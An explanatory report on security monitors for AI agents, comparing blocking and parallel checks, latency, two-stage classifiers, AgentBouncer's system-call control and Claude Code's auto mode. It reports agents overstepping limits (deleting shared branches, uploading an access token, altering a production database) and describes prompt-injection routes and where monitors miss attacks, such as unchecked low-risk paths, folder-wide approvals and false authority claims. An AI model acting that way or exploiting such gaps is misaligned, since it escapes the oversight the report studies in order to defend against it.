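# Real-time AI agents and security monitoring: what checks cost in speed, and what lighter checks miss

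## How a security check slows an agent, and how cost and coverage are counted

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps, with little or no human input between them. To fix a failing program or rearrange a week of meetings, it runs commands, changes files, queries databases and sends messages until the task is done. Any of these actions can cause damage if the model misreads the task, follows instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, or pursues something nobody asked for. Operators therefore use monitors, which are rules, models or people that check what an agent reads, writes or does for signs of harm.

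Monitoring takes time and computing power. Someone running a coding agent overnight will hardly notice an extra half-second before each command, but a caller talking to a voice agent will notice it at every reply. Where speed matters, operators use a lighter monitor, check fewer actions, or check them afterwards, and each choice lets some harmful actions through. Calculating how many get through, and how much time and computing power each choice saves, requires knowing where in the agent's work the check happens.

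### The agent loop

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides an agent's work into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Many agents skip some of these stages, and a shorter loop is enough to discuss timing. The model reads the request and the rest of its context, decides what to do, and issues a tool call, which is one request to run a command, read or change data, or contact a service. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before the loop starts again. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, the period between one message from the user and the final reply.

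A check can run between any two steps in this loop. It can examine the user's request before the model reads it, the proposed tool call before the software executes it, or the tool's result before the model reads that. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, lets users add their own checks, including one kind that runs before a tool call and can block it and another that runs after the tool has finished.

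A check on a tool call's result can't stop that call, but it may be in time to stop the next one. If a fetched web page contains an attacker's instructions, the harm comes only when the model reads the page and follows them. *AgentRedBench* (2026) includes a small classifier for checking tool results, which takes a median of 39 milliseconds per result and 72 milliseconds at the 95th percentile (only one check in twenty takes longer).

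### Blocking, parallel and after-the-fact checks

A blocking check must finish before the action takes effect, so the agent waits for it. A parallel check runs while the agent carries on, and can interrupt it. An after-the-fact check examines completed actions. A check can prevent an effect only if it finishes first, and only blocking guarantees that. A parallel check may finish too late. If a command deletes a folder in 200 milliseconds and the monitor needs 500, the folder is gone before the monitor raises an alarm. But if the harm takes several steps, such as copying a database, compressing it and uploading the copy, an alarm half a second into the copying may still stop the upload.

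OpenAI's kit for building agents runs checks on the user's input in parallel with the agent by default. This minimizes delay, but the model may already have used tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) or run tools by the time a check fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting for the check to finish before starting the agent when the cost or risk of starting sooner is too high. It also advises developers to place validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because checks on the first input or the final output don't cover the tool calls in between.

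After-the-fact checks don't directly prevent anything, so their value depends on whether someone can still reverse the action. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel a leaked password, but cannot recall an email that a stranger has read. In Claude Code, a check becomes after-the-fact when a user sets it to run in the background so that the agent need not wait. Anthropic explains that such a check cannot block the action because the action has already completed.

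Even a blocking check needs a rule for what happens when it returns no verdict. In Claude Code, if a check before a tool call exceeds its time limit, the call by default continues through the normal permission process. Users who want a timeout to stop the call must set the check to block on failure. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed, meaning that the action does not go ahead if the review times out. When a monitor is too overloaded to respond in time, failing open lets the agent continue without that check, while failing closed stops the agent.

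### How delay accumulates

Added latency is the extra waiting time a check causes. With blocking checks, it adds up over the run, so a half-second check at each of 100 steps adds 50 seconds. Whether that is a large delay depends on the agent's own speed. In a test over 277 tool-use steps in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step, and the guard that reviewed each step added 1.57 seconds, or about 42%. At those speeds, a 100-step run would grow from 375 seconds to 532. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that returned only a verdict of safe or unsafe, took 0.15 seconds per step in the same test.

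Averages of this kind conceal the slow cases, and long runs are good at finding them. Suppose that 99 checks in 100 take half a second and the remaining one takes ten, because a server is busy or the case is hard. The chance that a run of 100 steps meets at least one slow check is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The median check still takes half a second, yet most runs stall at least once. (The formula treats slow checks as independent. In practice they bunch together when a service is overloaded, so some runs will meet many and others none.)

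Several checks at the same step can run side by side, so that the agent waits only for the slowest. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* gives an idea of how much delay stacked checks add. Without guardrails, replies took 0.91 seconds on average and the system caught 75% of policy violations. Content moderation raised these figures to 1.29 seconds and 83%. Adding a detector for jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and a topic filter raised them to 1.44 seconds and 98.9%. Most of the added delay therefore came with content moderation, and most of the improvement in detection came with the other two checks. However, NVIDIA was testing its own product on 215 chatbot interactions. The checks add about half a second once per reply for a chatbot, but may add it at every step for an agent.

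### Coverage as a product of three shares

A harmful action can escape because it takes a path that the check does not watch, because the monitor examines it and passes it as harmless, or because the correct verdict comes too late. Each of these has its own measure. Reach is the share of an agent's actions that pass through the check at all. Recall is the share of harmful actions examined that the monitor recognises; the rest is the miss rate. Timeliness is the share of those correct verdicts that arrive soon enough to prevent or undo the harm. Then

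coverage = reach × recall × timeliness.

This product is a bookkeeping device for setting very different systems side by side, and no established standard.

Suppose a company's agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions in a year, and 90% of them go through monitored tools. A parallel monitor detects 80% of the harmful actions it examines, and 70% of its alarms come in time to stop the action. The monitor therefore examines 900 of the actions, detects 720 and stops 504. Its coverage is about 50%, although its test score alone would suggest 80%. Of the 496 actions that were not stopped, 100 did not go through the monitored tools, 180 were examined but not detected, and 216 were detected too late.

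The company could buy a better model and raise recall to 95%, which would lift coverage to about 60%. Making the existing check blocking would instead raise timeliness to 100% and coverage to 72%, but the agent would have to wait at every step. If users complain and the company limits the blocking check to its most sensitive tools, reducing reach to 50%, coverage drops to 40%, below its original level.

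The multiplication is exact only if each share is a share of harmful actions. Operators usually know reach for actions of all kinds, but reach for harmful actions can be much lower, because an attacker who learns which paths lack a check will use those. *guardscope* (2026) therefore sorts paths, rather than actions, into checked, bypassed and prevented.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a published precedent for combining recall with timing. Its early intervention rate is the fraction of detected harmful runs in which the monitor's first alarm falls on the first harmful step or within the three steps after it. Multiplying this rate by recall gives the share of all harmful runs caught early. The researchers tested monitors on 108 harmful and 108 harmless coding runs, all written by language models. A language-model judge, which was asked to decide whether each step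 was harmful, had a recall of 95.4% and an early intervention rate of 0.89, so it caught 85% of harmful runs early. A filter of 847 text patterns had a recall of 86.1% but an early intervention rate of only 0.23, so it caught 20% early. Most of the filter's alarms went off on harmless steps before the first harmful step.

The filter's premature alarms would also have halted the harmful runs if the operator had obeyed them, but the filter flagged 77.8% of the harmless runs too, so obeying it would have halted nearly everything. The measure also counts an alarm as "early" if it comes up to three steps after the harm begins, which is too late if the first harmful step deletes the database. The judge does well even without that allowance, since its median alarm came on the step where the harm began.

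### Two-stage checks

The commonest way to save money on monitoring is a two-stage check, or cascade, in which a cheap monitor sees everything and passes only suspicious items to a costlier one. The idea is older than language models: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the foundational work to Viola and Jones, who used it in 2001 to find objects in images quickly. If the cheap stage costs c1 per item, the costly one c2, and the escalation rate e is the share of items passed on, then

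expected cost per item = c1 + e × c2.

A security check's overhead may be seconds, tokens or money. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a language-model judge takes 1.2 seconds per call, and an average run makes two tool calls that need a decision, so judging both would add 2.4 seconds. Fast deterministic checks settle most cases and leave 3.1% of decisions to the judge. The expected delay per run is therefore 2 × 0.031 × 1.2, or roughly 0.07 seconds, plus a few milliseconds for the fast checks. The paper reports 0.073 seconds.

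Harmful actions are usually rare, so nearly everything a first stage escalates is a false alarm. Its false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions it flags) therefore largely determines e, and so the total cost. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal numbers, are attractive as first stages because they also make c1 tiny.

The average again overstates the time saved in the slowest cases. In *CT0* (2026), a two-stage check for risky agent behaviour took 133 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 when the second stage examined every case. At the 95th percentile the gap was much narrower, at 638 milliseconds compared with 729. Escalated cases go through both stages, so users whose actions look suspicious save little time. The first stage escalated 21 of 236 cases, almost 9%, and the slowest 5% consisted of such cases.

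The operator gives up recall, because a harmful action is caught only if both stages flag it. The pair can therefore never have higher recall than the lighter stage alone. If each stage recognises 90% of harmful actions and they err independently, the pair recognises 81%. On the same assumption, if each stage flags 5% of harmless actions, the pair flags 0.25%. But independence is an optimistic assumption. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that two monitors from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that two prompts to one model amount to "one detector with extra latency". In that extreme case, the second stage removes no false alarms.

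A different design escalates the traffic that the first stage clears and counts a flag from either stage. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this screening, and uses confirmation for the design in which both stages must flag. Screening catches some of what the first stage misses, but because the first stage clears most traffic, most traffic is escalated, so e approaches 1 and the saving mostly disappears. The paper also corrects an earlier calculation that combined the low cost of confirmation with the high detection of screening, since no single system can have both.

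*StepShield* tested a hybrid in which a pattern filter flagged or cleared the runs it was confident about and passed only the uncertain ones to the judge. The hybrid's recall was 75.9%, lower than for the filter or the judge alone, and it still raised an alarm on 44.4% of harmless runs. Even a good judge could not correct the filter's confident mistakes, because those runs never reached it.

### False alarms over a long run

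If a check wrongly flags a harmless action with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at 1%, a harmless run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of being interrupted. At 0.1%, the chance is still about 10%. To keep it below 5%, the operator needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per action. In practice, false alarms cluster, as slow checks do, because some kinds of legitimate work look suspicious at every step. The formula then overstates how many runs are interrupted and underestimates the number of false alarms in each affected run.

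Small tests cannot establish false alarm rates that low. The classifier in *AgentRedBench* flagged none of 110 realistic harmless tool results, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate runs up to 2.7%. At that upper end, 94% of runs with 100 tool results would have at least one false alarm.

How much attention an alarm deserves also depends on how common harmful runs are. Felicia and colleagues calculate this for a setting where 8.1% of runs are harmful. The judge flags 5.6% of harmless runs, and about 60% of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 9% of the pattern filter's. If one run in a thousand were harmful, less than 2% of the same judge's alarms would be correct.

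### What each measure of cost leaves out

Median latency leaves out the slow cases, and a 95th percentile for single checks doesn't show the total delay over a whole run. Both also depend on which runs the researchers timed. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports that a parallel monitor increased response time by only 4% in one test, but all the timings come from runs under attack, where the monitor can save time by ending a run early. The figure excludes ordinary users, who are most of the traffic.

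Compute overhead, the extra computation a monitor needs as a share of what the monitored model uses, is a poor guide to delay. A large monitor running in parallel may use a lot of hardware without delaying anyone, while a tiny one on a distant server delays every call. Token counts are a poor guide too. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), an agent defended by Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times the tokens of an undefended agent on ordinary tasks but took 3.7 times as long. With Progent, a rival defence, the agent used 3.7 times the tokens but took 1.2 times as long. The better choice depends on whether the operator is short of money or of time. A single system can also increase the two by different proportions. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which uses a language model to judge critical system calls, added 38% to the cost of a programming task and 79% to its duration, from 60 seconds to 108.

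Reported overhead often leaves out the time spent waiting for people. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that its controls add about 0.1% to running time, or 41 to 69 milliseconds a round. That figure excludes the wait for approval, which is listed separately at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds a round, at least fourteen times as long.

Security checks also take up reviewers' time, and a faster monitor can take up more of it. Llama Guard returned a verdict in 0.15 seconds but gave no explanation, so the operator had to re-examine the whole situation by hand. The slower guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* supplied a reason and, where needed, a question. With 10,000 harmless runs a day and a 5.6% false-alarm rate, an operator would have 560 alarms to clear each day, which would take about 47 hours at five minutes each. Those hours don't measure how carefully reviewers check each alarm. *ScopeJudge* (2026)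 treats a false alarm as less serious than a miss, because a false alarm only sends a legitimate call to a human, while a miss lets a violation go ahead. But it warns that many false alarms risk approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without scrutiny.

Work is also lost when an agent drops a task after a wrongful block or when users stop giving it tasks. Measured latency may even improve when this happens, because halted runs are short. Completion rates reflect some of the loss if the researchers also ran the same tasks without the check, but they do not include users who switched the monitor off.

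Few publications report enough of these figures to judge a defence. Shahriar and colleagues examined 92 papers that propose or test defences for agents. The largest group, 36 papers (39.1%), covers cost only qualitatively or theoretically. Another 23 report security and the effect on normal work but cover delay in less depth, and 15 report security and computation. Only 18 (19.6%) report security, usefulness, delay and token or money cost together. The delays in their illustrative table range from 0.06 milliseconds for a light filter to about 30 minutes for a forensic investigation, but they warn that the entries can't be compared with one another because each comes from its own task, workload and hardware.

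Delays also need to be compared in the same unit. GuardAgent, one of the defences in that table, needs 6.3 seconds per task, while the guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* needs 1.57 seconds per step. An average case in *SAFETY SENTRY* involved five or six steps, so its guard adds nearly nine seconds in total, even though its reported figure is a quarter of GuardAgent's.

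## Checking tool calls in the laboratory: fast filters, language-model judges and system-call control

Two experiments from 2026 measured delay and detection on the same attacks, so we can work out how much an extra half-second of checking improves detection. In the first, from March, monitors compared each proposed tool call with the user's task before the call ran. The second, in *AgentBouncer*, checked what a tool did to the computer while the tool was running.

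### Judging a tool call against the task

The March experiment was part of a proposal for a layered governance architecture that combines a restricted environment for tools, a monitor that checks each tool call, access controls between agents, and a log. Nearly all the delay comes from the monitor. When the full system handled 100 calls, the median delay was about 980 milliseconds, and the other parts contributed only about 18 of those.

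The monitor reads the task and the proposed call, then answers "allow" or "block" with a one-sentence reason. For example, if the user asked for a summary of meeting notes and the agent proposes to download and run a script from an unfamiliar site, the monitor should block the call. The test set held 457 malicious calls. In 141 of them, the attacker had added instructions to the task itself; in 180, the instructions were in a document that the agent read; and in 136, they were in poisoned entries in a collection of texts that the agent searched. A separate 464 harmless calls were used to measure false positives. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the samples in Chinese and translated them into English, so each result below has a Chinese and an English figure.

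BART-MNLI, the fastest monitor in the table below, is a text-inference model. It estimates whether one text follows from another, in this case whether the tool call follows from the task. A smaller model of the same kind, mDeBERTa-NLI, took 126 milliseconds on the Chinese samples but stopped no attacks. The other monitors in the table are general language models used as judges. Four of them ran on a single consumer graphics card, and GPT-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's servers. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The last two rows are two-stage checks that ran Qwen3.5-9B first.

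| Monitor | Median delay in ms (Chinese / English) | Attacks stopped | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 204 / 258 | 9.6% / 8.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 482 / 497 | 95.8% / 94.3% | 27.5% / 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 639 / 723 | 98.0% / 97.8% | 37.5% / 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 883 / 1,163 | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,023 / 1,127 | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% |
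| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,981 / 2,166 | 96.5% / 95.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 2,658 / 2,979 | 95.6% / 94.7% | 6.0% / 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 2,779 / 3,001 | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% |

Qwen3.5-4B takes about a quarter of a second longer than BART-MNLI and raises detection from under 10% to about 95%. Even slower monitors detect little more, and the main difference is how many harmless calls each one blocks. Qwen3.5-4B blocks more than one in four. If errors were independent, a run of ten harmless calls would have a 4% chance of finishing without a wrongful block with Qwen3.5-4B (at the Chinese rate), 36% with Qwen2.5-14B and 72% with GPT-4o-mini. An operator who chose Qwen3.5-4B to save 400 milliseconds per call would probably spend far more time than that clearing false alarms.

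GPT-4o-mini's low false-positive rate may be partly due to its having generated the harmless calls it was judging. The study's author could not rule this out. GPT-4o-mini's slowest responses are also worse than its median suggests. One call in a hundred took more than 2.9 seconds in Chinese and 3.7 in English, compared with 1.5 and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-14B on the local graphics card.

### Why the two-stage checks were slowest

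In the two-stage versions, any call that Qwen3.5-9B blocked went to a second judge, and the system blocked it only if both judges agreed. This is why false positives fell so far. The delay follows from the formula for a two-stage check, c1 + e × c2, where c1 and c2 are the delays of the two stages and e is the escalation rate. The first stage escalates the attacks it recognises and the harmless calls it wrongly blocks. Attacks made up 49.6% of the test calls, so for the Chinese samples

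e = 0.965 × 0.496 + 0.341 × 0.504 ≈ 0.65.

The rate was 0.59 in English. With GPT-4o-mini as the second stage, the expected delay in Chinese is 1,981 + 0.65 × 1,023, or about 2,650 milliseconds. The measured median was slightly higher, at 2,779 milliseconds, because more than half the calls, including the median one, went through both stages.

A first stage saves time only if c1 is less than (1 − e) × c2, which here is about 360 milliseconds. Qwen3.5-9B took 1,981 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as GPT-4o-mini, the judge whose calls it was supposed to reduce, so the pair would be slower than GPT-4o-mini alone at any escalation rate.

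The escalation rate is high partly because half the calls in the test set were attacks. If attacks were 1% of calls, e would fall to about 0.35, and nearly all the escalated calls would be false positives from the first stage. The expected delay would still be 2.3 seconds.

Compared with GPT-4o-mini alone, the pair added about 1.8 seconds to each Chinese call and reduced false positives from 3.2% to 1.9%. Over 1,000 harmless calls, that adds about 29 minutes of waiting and avoids 13 wrongful blocks, or more than two minutes per block avoided. In English, where GPT-4o-mini made more mistakes, the added wait was about 33 seconds per block avoided. The 33-second wait may be worthwhile if a person has to clear every block, although the pair also stopped slightly fewer attacks.

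Writing the one-sentence reason caused much of the delay. When the researcher limited Qwen3.5-9B to 10 tokens of output instead of 50, its median delay on the Chinese calls fell from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds. It still stopped 96.3% of attacks, and its false-positive rate fell to 29.3%. With this faster first stage, the formula gives the pair a delay of about 0.94 seconds on the test set, slightly less than GPT-4o-mini alone, and about 0.61 seconds if attacks are 1% of calls. These two delays for the pair are calculated, not measured. The shorter output may leave a human reviewer without an explanation for the block.

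*Agent-Sentry* shows how much the choice of first stage affects delay. Its fast checks leave only about 3% of decisions to a judge. When the researchers replaced its learned classifier with rules, the average delay rose from 0.07 to 0.74 seconds per run. The rules ran just as quickly, so the judge must have received more decisions, roughly 31% by calculation. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Agent-Sentry reportedly detected 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. These results are similar to those of the better judges in the March experiment, but the attacks were different.

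### Sending low-risk calls through the fast filter

The write-up of the March experiment recommends sorting calls by risk. Low-risk calls, such as reading a file inside the restricted environment, would go through BART-MNLI, while deletions, external network requests and writes to important records would go to a language-model judge. However, BART-MNLI misses at least nine in ten attacks.

Suppose a fifth of attacks use calls that the operator has classed as low-risk. BART-MNLI checks those calls, and Qwen2.5-14B judges the rest. At the Chinese rates, recall is 0.2 × 0.096 + 0.8 × 0.982, or about 80.5%. With no check on the low-risk calls, it would be about 78.6%. BART-MNLI therefore adds some 200 milliseconds to each low-risk call and raises recall by about two percentage points. If half the attacks used low-risk calls, recall would be about 54% with BART-MNLI and 49% without it.

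Sorting calls by risk can still make sense. Reading a confidential file does limited damage until the agent sends the contents somewhere, and the stronger judge would check the call that sends them. But then the sorting rule provides the protection, and the operator could skip BART-MNLI altogether. If calls rated low-risk can do harm by themselves, they need a monitor that recognises that harm.

BART-MNLI's scores may be more useful than its verdicts. In English, they ranked a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless call 88% of the time. The study reports that the best threshold detects only 8.1% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with that ranking unless "best" means no false positives. A ranking that good mathematically guarantees that some threshold catches at least 40% of attacks with 20% false positives. That minimum is still much worse than Qwen3.5-4B, which catches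 94% with 29% false positives.

### Checking what a tool does while it runs

A judge that sees only the tool call can miss harm done inside the tool. The March experiment included 120 calls to malicious plugins, which did their advertised job but also did something covert, such as sending a document to an outside address. The judges with tolerable false-positive rates stopped 75–94% of these calls, partly because the covert part was visible in the call. By contrast, one of AgentBouncer's test attacks was not visible in the call. A tool called validate_patch checked the agent's code as promised while trying to delete a sensitive system file in the background.

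AgentBouncer therefore checks system calls. These are requests that a program must make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Linux's seccomp feature runs a small filter on system calls before the kernel executes them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives only the call's number and raw arguments, and cannot look up the file name that an argument points to. But it can pass the call to an outside program for a decision. That program should copy the file name into its own memory before deciding. Otherwise, the monitored program could get a harmless name approved and then replace it with another.

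AgentBouncer is such an outside program. It first looks for an identical request that it has already decided during the same run. If there is none, it checks a stored profile of 60 rules, which allow actions that almost any task needs, such as running standard system programs and loading shared libraries. It then checks whether an earlier decision approved the whole folder. If none of these checks settles the request, it goes to the arbiter, a language model that receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the requested access.

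The arbiter decides whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. It denies unsafe requests regardless of need, and it requires more confidence that the access is safe when the need is weaker. For example, it may allow an agent setting up a user's command line to add a line to ~/.bashrc, a file that runs whenever a terminal opens, but it would deny the same write from an agent editing a project's description.

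Network traffic needs an extra step because the kernel has access only to a numerical address and a port, and the contents are usually encrypted. AgentBouncer forces all outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the arbiter can read the full web address and the data being sent.

An ordinary programming task produced 28,167 decisions on average. The stored profile settled 96.69% of them, and reused decisions settled another 3.28%. This left an average of 7.8 decisions per task for the arbiter.

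### Detection and delay compared

The researchers tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks while the agent tried to fix real software faults. The attacks combined 85 goals with four ways of delivering them: an instruction in the prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a poisoned code repository. In a separate test, the researchers measured time and cost on 85 tasks without an attack.

The researchers compared AgentBouncer with several existing defences. AgentSentinel monitors events on the computer and uses a language model to check them. AgentSpec compares each tool call with hand-written rules. The researchers also ran the safety classifier Llama Guard on the initial prompt and, in a separate test, on every tool call.

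| Defence | Attacks stopped | Tasks solved without attack | Model calls per task | Added time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 71.5% | 0 | – | – |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 15.9% | 75.3% | 1 | −6% | 5% |
| AgentSpec | 71.2% | 63.5% | 0 | −2% | 12% |
| AgentSentinel | 66.2% | 76.5% | 63.7 | 356% | 364% |
| AgentBouncer | 89.4% | 72.9% | 7.8 | 79% | 38% |

(Negative times are probably chance variation between runs, and so are differences of a few points in tasks solved.)

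The single Llama Guard query adds almost no delay because it checks only the prompt. It stopped about half the attacks in the prompt and almost none of those hidden in a tool or repository. Checking every tool call with Llama Guard stopped 88.5% of attacks, close to AgentBouncer's rate, but it also blocked 71.6% of harmless tool calls, and the agent solved only 1.2% of its tasks.

AgentSpec's rules also blocked legitimate work. One rule refused any use of Python, which accounts for all the planted-script attacks that AgentSpec stopped and most of those it stopped in poisoned repositories. It also prevented the agent from testing its own code, and about a quarter of harmless tool calls failed. AgentSpec stopped only 10.6% of attacks that used malicious tools, because calls to those tools contain nothing suspicious. The overall figure of 71.2% overstates its performance, since the rules encode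 patterns from RedCode-Exec, the collection of risky code from which the researchers took their attack goals. *AgentSpec* (2025) reports that rules written by a language model caught 87.26% of risky code in the same collection, and that some failures came from overfitting, where a rule covered only the files named in its examples.

AgentSentinel missed attacks mostly because it checked too late or had too little information. In the comparison, it judged events after they had happened and killed the responsible process if it found them unsafe. In 24 attacks the full damage had already occurred, and in 37 more the block came after a partial effect. For network attacks, it could not see the address or contents of a web request, and it judged the attacker's connection safe in 32 of 100 cases (AgentBouncer did so in 2).

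Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a different account of their system in *AgentSentinel*. They write that it suspends each sensitive operation until an audit has finished, which would make it a blocking check, and that it stopped 79.6% of attacks in their own set of 60 scenarios. The two accounts may be compatible if the system suspends a process only after noticing an operation that has already begun. An operator considering AgentSentinel would need to test when the suspension begins, because a late suspension protects much less.

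Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer were steps that don't look clearly malicious in isolation, such as reading a sensitive file without doing anything with it. Five of the 20 attacks that wrote malicious code into ~/.bashrc succeeded because the arbiter detects a program's attempt to write to a file but not the content being written.

AgentBouncer's false alarms were also less disruptive. It wrongly denied a system call in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, a rate similar to AgentSentinel's 2.5%. But AgentSentinel kills the process, while AgentBouncer refuses only the single system call, which most programs can cope with. As a result, only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed under AgentBouncer.

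### Fewer checks or faster checks

AgentBouncer lengthened an average task from 60 seconds to 108, an increase of about 47 seconds before rounding, or 6.0 seconds for each of 7.8 decisions. The researchers measured the arbiter at 3.3 seconds per call, so its calls account for only about 26 of the 47 seconds. Passing some 28,000 system calls to an outside program, at a little under a millisecond each, presumably takes most of the other 21 seconds.

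AgentSentinel made 63.7 model calls, which added about 214 seconds, or 3.4 seconds per call. Each call took about as long as one of the arbiter's and cost about the same, roughly a twentieth of a cent. AgentBouncer is cheaper and faster because it calls a model about one-eighth as often.

The researchers also replayed their logs and found that, without the stored profile and reused decisions, the arbiter would have had to judge 28,164 requests per task, taking 25.5 hours and costing about $13. No plausible increase in model speed would make that practical. With the profile and reuse, only 7.8 decisions per task remain, and a faster model does help. If the arbiter answered in half a second, as Qwen3.5-4B did in the March experiment, the task would take about 86 seconds instead of 108. With an instant arbiter it would still take about 82 seconds, because the interception itself takes time.

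Consulting the arbiter less often can make the agent less useful or less secure. When the researchers removed the arbiter and denied everything outside the stored profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. Reusing decisions for whole folders allowed two of the 36 successful attacks. In one, the arbiter let a harmless search read a file about the processor but approved the entire /sys folder, so a malicious tool could later read a kernel setting there without review.

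*VIGIL* (2026) reduces model calls further, to one per run. A language model translates the behavioural rules into logical constraints, and a solver checks the agent's actions against them. The average overhead was 4.38 seconds per run, with 92.5% of that spent on the translation. The overhead did not grow with the length of the run, and on a 60-second task it would add about 7%. The solver cannot catch violations of anything the translation leaves out.

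Checks can also slow an agent indirectly. The rules in *AgentSpec* take an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate for coding agents, but in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), harmless retail and airline tasks took 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 333 without it. Checks that fast would have to run tens of thousands of times to add 76 seconds, so the agent more likely spent the extra time trying other routes after a block. If so, a filter's speed is a poor guide to the delay users experience.

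### Benchmark attacks and real traffic

Half the calls in the March experiment were attacks. In ordinary use the share would be far smaller, so most blocks would be mistakes. By the study's calculations, if 1% of calls were malicious, 22.7% of GPT-4o-mini's blocks would be correct at the Chinese rates, compared with 32.8% for the two-stage check that ends with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8% for Qwen3.5-9B alone. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, about 0.3% of GPT-4o-mini's blocks would be correct.

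Real attackers also adapt to the monitor. When the researcher wrote 30 calls to deceive the judges, detection fell to 50% for GPT-4o-mini and 63% for both Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. False claims of authority worked best, with the judges stopping only 30–50% of them. Thirty calls are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large. Wording affected detection even without any intent to deceive. The same three judges' detection rates were 12 to 18 percentage points lower on 40 malicious plugin calls written directly in English than on the machine-translated ones.

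AgentBouncer's 340 attacks cover only 17 categories, each with five slight variations delivered by four routes. All 36 successful attacks fell in six of those categories. The overall success rate of 10.6% therefore depends heavily on the mix of categories, and an attacker who knew which six worked would concentrate on them.

The measured delay also depends on the mix of harmless work. The researchers built the stored profile partly from system calls observed while running a coding agent, then tested it on one coding agent fixing faults. Other work might need files and services that the profile doesn't cover. If 0.1% of decisions reached the arbiter instead of 0.03%, it would judge 28 requests per task, and the delay it adds would rise from 26 seconds to 93.

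## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of human approval

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company warned that so many prompts cause approval fatigue. Some users avoided the prompts with a setting that lets the agent act without asking.

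A perfectly careful user would accept 93% of the prompts if 93% of the commands were harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Even careful approval takes time, and an agent working overnight stops at the first prompt until someone answers it.

In auto mode, which Anthropic released that month as a research preview, a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier is a language-model judge that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. Because it is a blocking check, its correct verdicts always arrive in time, so its coverage depends only on its reach and recall.

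Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would have approved. Agents at the company had deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database.

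### One request through three tiers

Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent starts by searching the project's files. Searching and reading change nothing, so they belong to the first of Anthropic's three tiers, a list of safe tools that run without a check. This tier also includes the user's own rules, so a command the user has pre-approved, such as one that starts the project's tests, also skips the check. Auto mode ignores rules that permit almost anything, such as one that allows any Python program to run, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

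The agent next removes the old branches from a list in the project's documentation. Edits to files inside the project are the second tier, and they also run without a classifier call or added delay. Anthropic reasons that routine coding should not have to wait, and that the user can review the edit later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

Finally, the agent issues a shell command that deletes a dozen branches from the shared server. The command goes to the classifier, which checks everything outside the first two tiers, including web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The classifier has more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside or bypassing review, and its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. It should block the command, because the deletion is irreversible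 and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's November 2026 documentation lists some exceptions. Edits to git's internal files, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. Commands that would delete the user's home directory or the whole disk skip the classifier, and in a terminal the user has two minutes to approve them before Claude Code refuses. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier returns no verdict, but if a check added by the user fails, the action goes ahead by default.

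### A one-token filter followed by reasoning

The classifier's first stage outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage gives the model the same input with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. In Anthropic's test on real traffic, only 8.5% of harmless actions went to the second stage.

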